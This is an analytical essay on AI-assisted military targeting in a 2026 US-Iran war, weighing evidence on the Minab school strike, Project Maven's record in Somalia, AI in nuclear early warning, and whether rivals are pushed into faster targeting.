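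Accounts of the result also conflict. Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Turse (2026) concludes in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. In late November, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking US forces and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Cooper and Turse could both be partly right, because Cooper is describing damage to Iran's forces and Turse is assessing the president's aims.

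According to Axios's sources, Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. After that, choosing targets faster could achieve very little. Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again, even with AI.

The war is good evidence that fast targeting isn't enough to win. It doesn't show that speed was useless, because nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone. Iran might have fired more missiles in the first week, for instance.

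### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, roughly an hour after the bombing began, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. An Iranian governor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave the time. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security describes fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, a US-made cruise missile, and a video of a Tomahawk striking the Iranian naval facility next to the school that day. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault.

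The school stood on land that had once belonged to the naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The preliminary inquiry reportedly traced the strike to an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency classification of the site. If so, the US records had been wrong for years before anyone used AI to plan the attack.

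Accounts differ on why nobody corrected them. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and said the early speculation about AI was wrong. In July, CNN's sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had dismantled its programme for protecting civilians the year before.

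In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates this by naming only AI. RT en Español, a Russian state outlet, adds in *Bloomberg* (2026) that officials said the Pentagon had too little time to determine the targets definitively.

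Outsiders can be fairly sure that a US missile hit the school and that the targeting data was old, and they know that US forces used Maven in the campaign. They don't know whether Maven or any other AI proposed the school as a target, or whether anyone skipped a check because of it. That claim rests on anonymous accounts of a document the Pentagon hasn't published, and Central Command declined in March to comment on AI's role.

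Both explanations could be true, since an old record could have started the error and a civilian-protection office with enough staff might have caught it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may stop verifying information because they assume the software "already cross-checks everything". Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which simply copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

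More time would have helped if someone had used it to look at a recent image. At ten minutes per target, comparing 1,000 targets with current imagery would take 167 hours, or about one working day for 20 analysts. The base was a fixed target and the United States and Israel chose when to attack, so they probably caused any shortage of time for checking it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

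The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document had been nearly finished for months, but that the Pentagon would hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that it was still unreleased.

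At a congressional hearing on AI targeting on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike fits that concern, whatever part AI played in it. If Cooper is right that people make every final decision, someone approved the strike without finding out that the building was a school.

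### Maven in Somalia

Maven was used earlier in Somalia, so the record there is longer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
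|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain because, by a rough calculation, a gap that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

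None of this shows that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The military no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe, and officers further down the chain of command could approve strikes. Those changes could have raised both numbers without any AI. The military may also have sent Maven to Somalia because it was already planning more strikes there. A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, all under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

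Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate, is better supported. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny notes that the published article included no response from the Pentagon.

The death counts are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars had counted between 71 and 139 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two. Airwars's newer minimum for just four years is 104, so it has presumably added cases or changed how it counts. The research institute New America gives a much lower figure of 6 to 31 civilian deaths from 219 strikes in Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). Later strikes will be harder to study because Africa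 Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria that shows both the appeal and the danger of catching fleeting targets. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software helped the force attack civilians.

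### Nuclear warning

In nuclear warning, a slow or wrong answer could be catastrophic. Leaders who want to launch their own missiles before an incoming strike destroys them have less than 30 minutes to do so. AI might recognise an enemy launch sooner, but Amoroso and colleagues argue that checking the alarm can use up the time gained.

Leaders can't safely act on an alarm without checking it, because nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system's alarms will mostly be false. Suppose the chance of an attack in any year is one in 1,000, and the system raises one false alarm every ten years. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. A system with a tenth as many false alarms would still raise about ten for every true one.

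In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing.

Checking a second sensor can show whether an alarm is real faster than tracing the AI's reasoning. In the example with 100 false alarms for every true one, suppose a separate radar wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 10,000 and nearly always confirms a real attack. An alarm the radar confirms is then about 99% likely to be real. But this depends on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes and on leaders seeing both results. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single confidence score could hide the kind of disagreement that helped Petrov.

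Leaders can also gain time without faster software. A country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can wait to see whether any warheads land.

### Do rivals force each other to go faster?

Even commanders who value careful review may fear that a rival won't wait. If one side's machines choose targets in seconds, the other side may have to match them or lose, although both would be safer if neither hurried. Invented scores, where a higher number is a better result, show how this works:

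| | Rival reviews carefully | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| We review carefully | We get 3 | We get 1 |
| We hurry | We get 4 | We get 2 |

Each side gains a point by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry and get 2 points each, although they would each get 3 if neither hurried.

This result depends on the payoff of 4 for hurrying against a careful rival, which assumes that hurrying does little harm to the side that hurries. But a force that rushes may waste missiles on empty buildings, shoot down its own aircraft or turn allies against it. If those mistakes cut the payoff to 2.5, the best reply to a careful rival is to be careful too. Hurrying is still the best reply to a rival who hurries, so each side needs some assurance that the other will be careful. Inspections or agreed limits could then slow both sides down, whereas with a payoff of 4 each side would have a reason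 to cheat.

The first version probably describes missile defence and close combat between drones, where a second can decide who survives. It describes planned strikes on fixed targets much less well. The United States and Israel attacked first in the 2026 war, so a faster Iranian targeting system did not force the pace on the first day. The pressure to hurry may have come from the attackers' own plans.

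### What would show that slower review loses battles

The Air Force's DASH experiments compared how fast and how well people and machines wrote plans, but they didn't test who would have won a battle. A direct test would have the same force fight a live opponent in repeated exercises, each randomly assigned a review time of 20 seconds or five minutes per target. The organisers would score mission success, the force's losses and its strikes on wrong targets.

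Such a test would need nearly 400 exercises with each review time to detect reliably that longer review lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 40%. Few armies could run that many with human staffs, so the organisers would also have to measure something that happens more often, such as launchers escaping during review.

Wartime records could supply some of that evidence. For each target, a command could log when sensors found it, when the software recommended a strike, when a person approved the strike and when the weapon arrived. Suppose 50 launchers escaped, 40 of them while an aircraft was on its way and only two during review. In that case, few more would probably escape if review took longer. If 40 had left during review and some had then fired on friendly troops, the argument for faster decisions would be much stronger.

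Raw comparisons between fast and slow reviews could mislead, because commanders tend to spend longer on difficult cases. Researchers could avoid this problem in exercises by assigning review times at random. In a real war, they would at least have to compare reviews of similar targets.

The same records should include the harm from mistakes. Otherwise, a command would count the launchers that escaped but not the civilians killed because of hurried approvals. Lewis sees the lack of such checks as a bigger risk than whether a human or a machine decides. He says a force that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.
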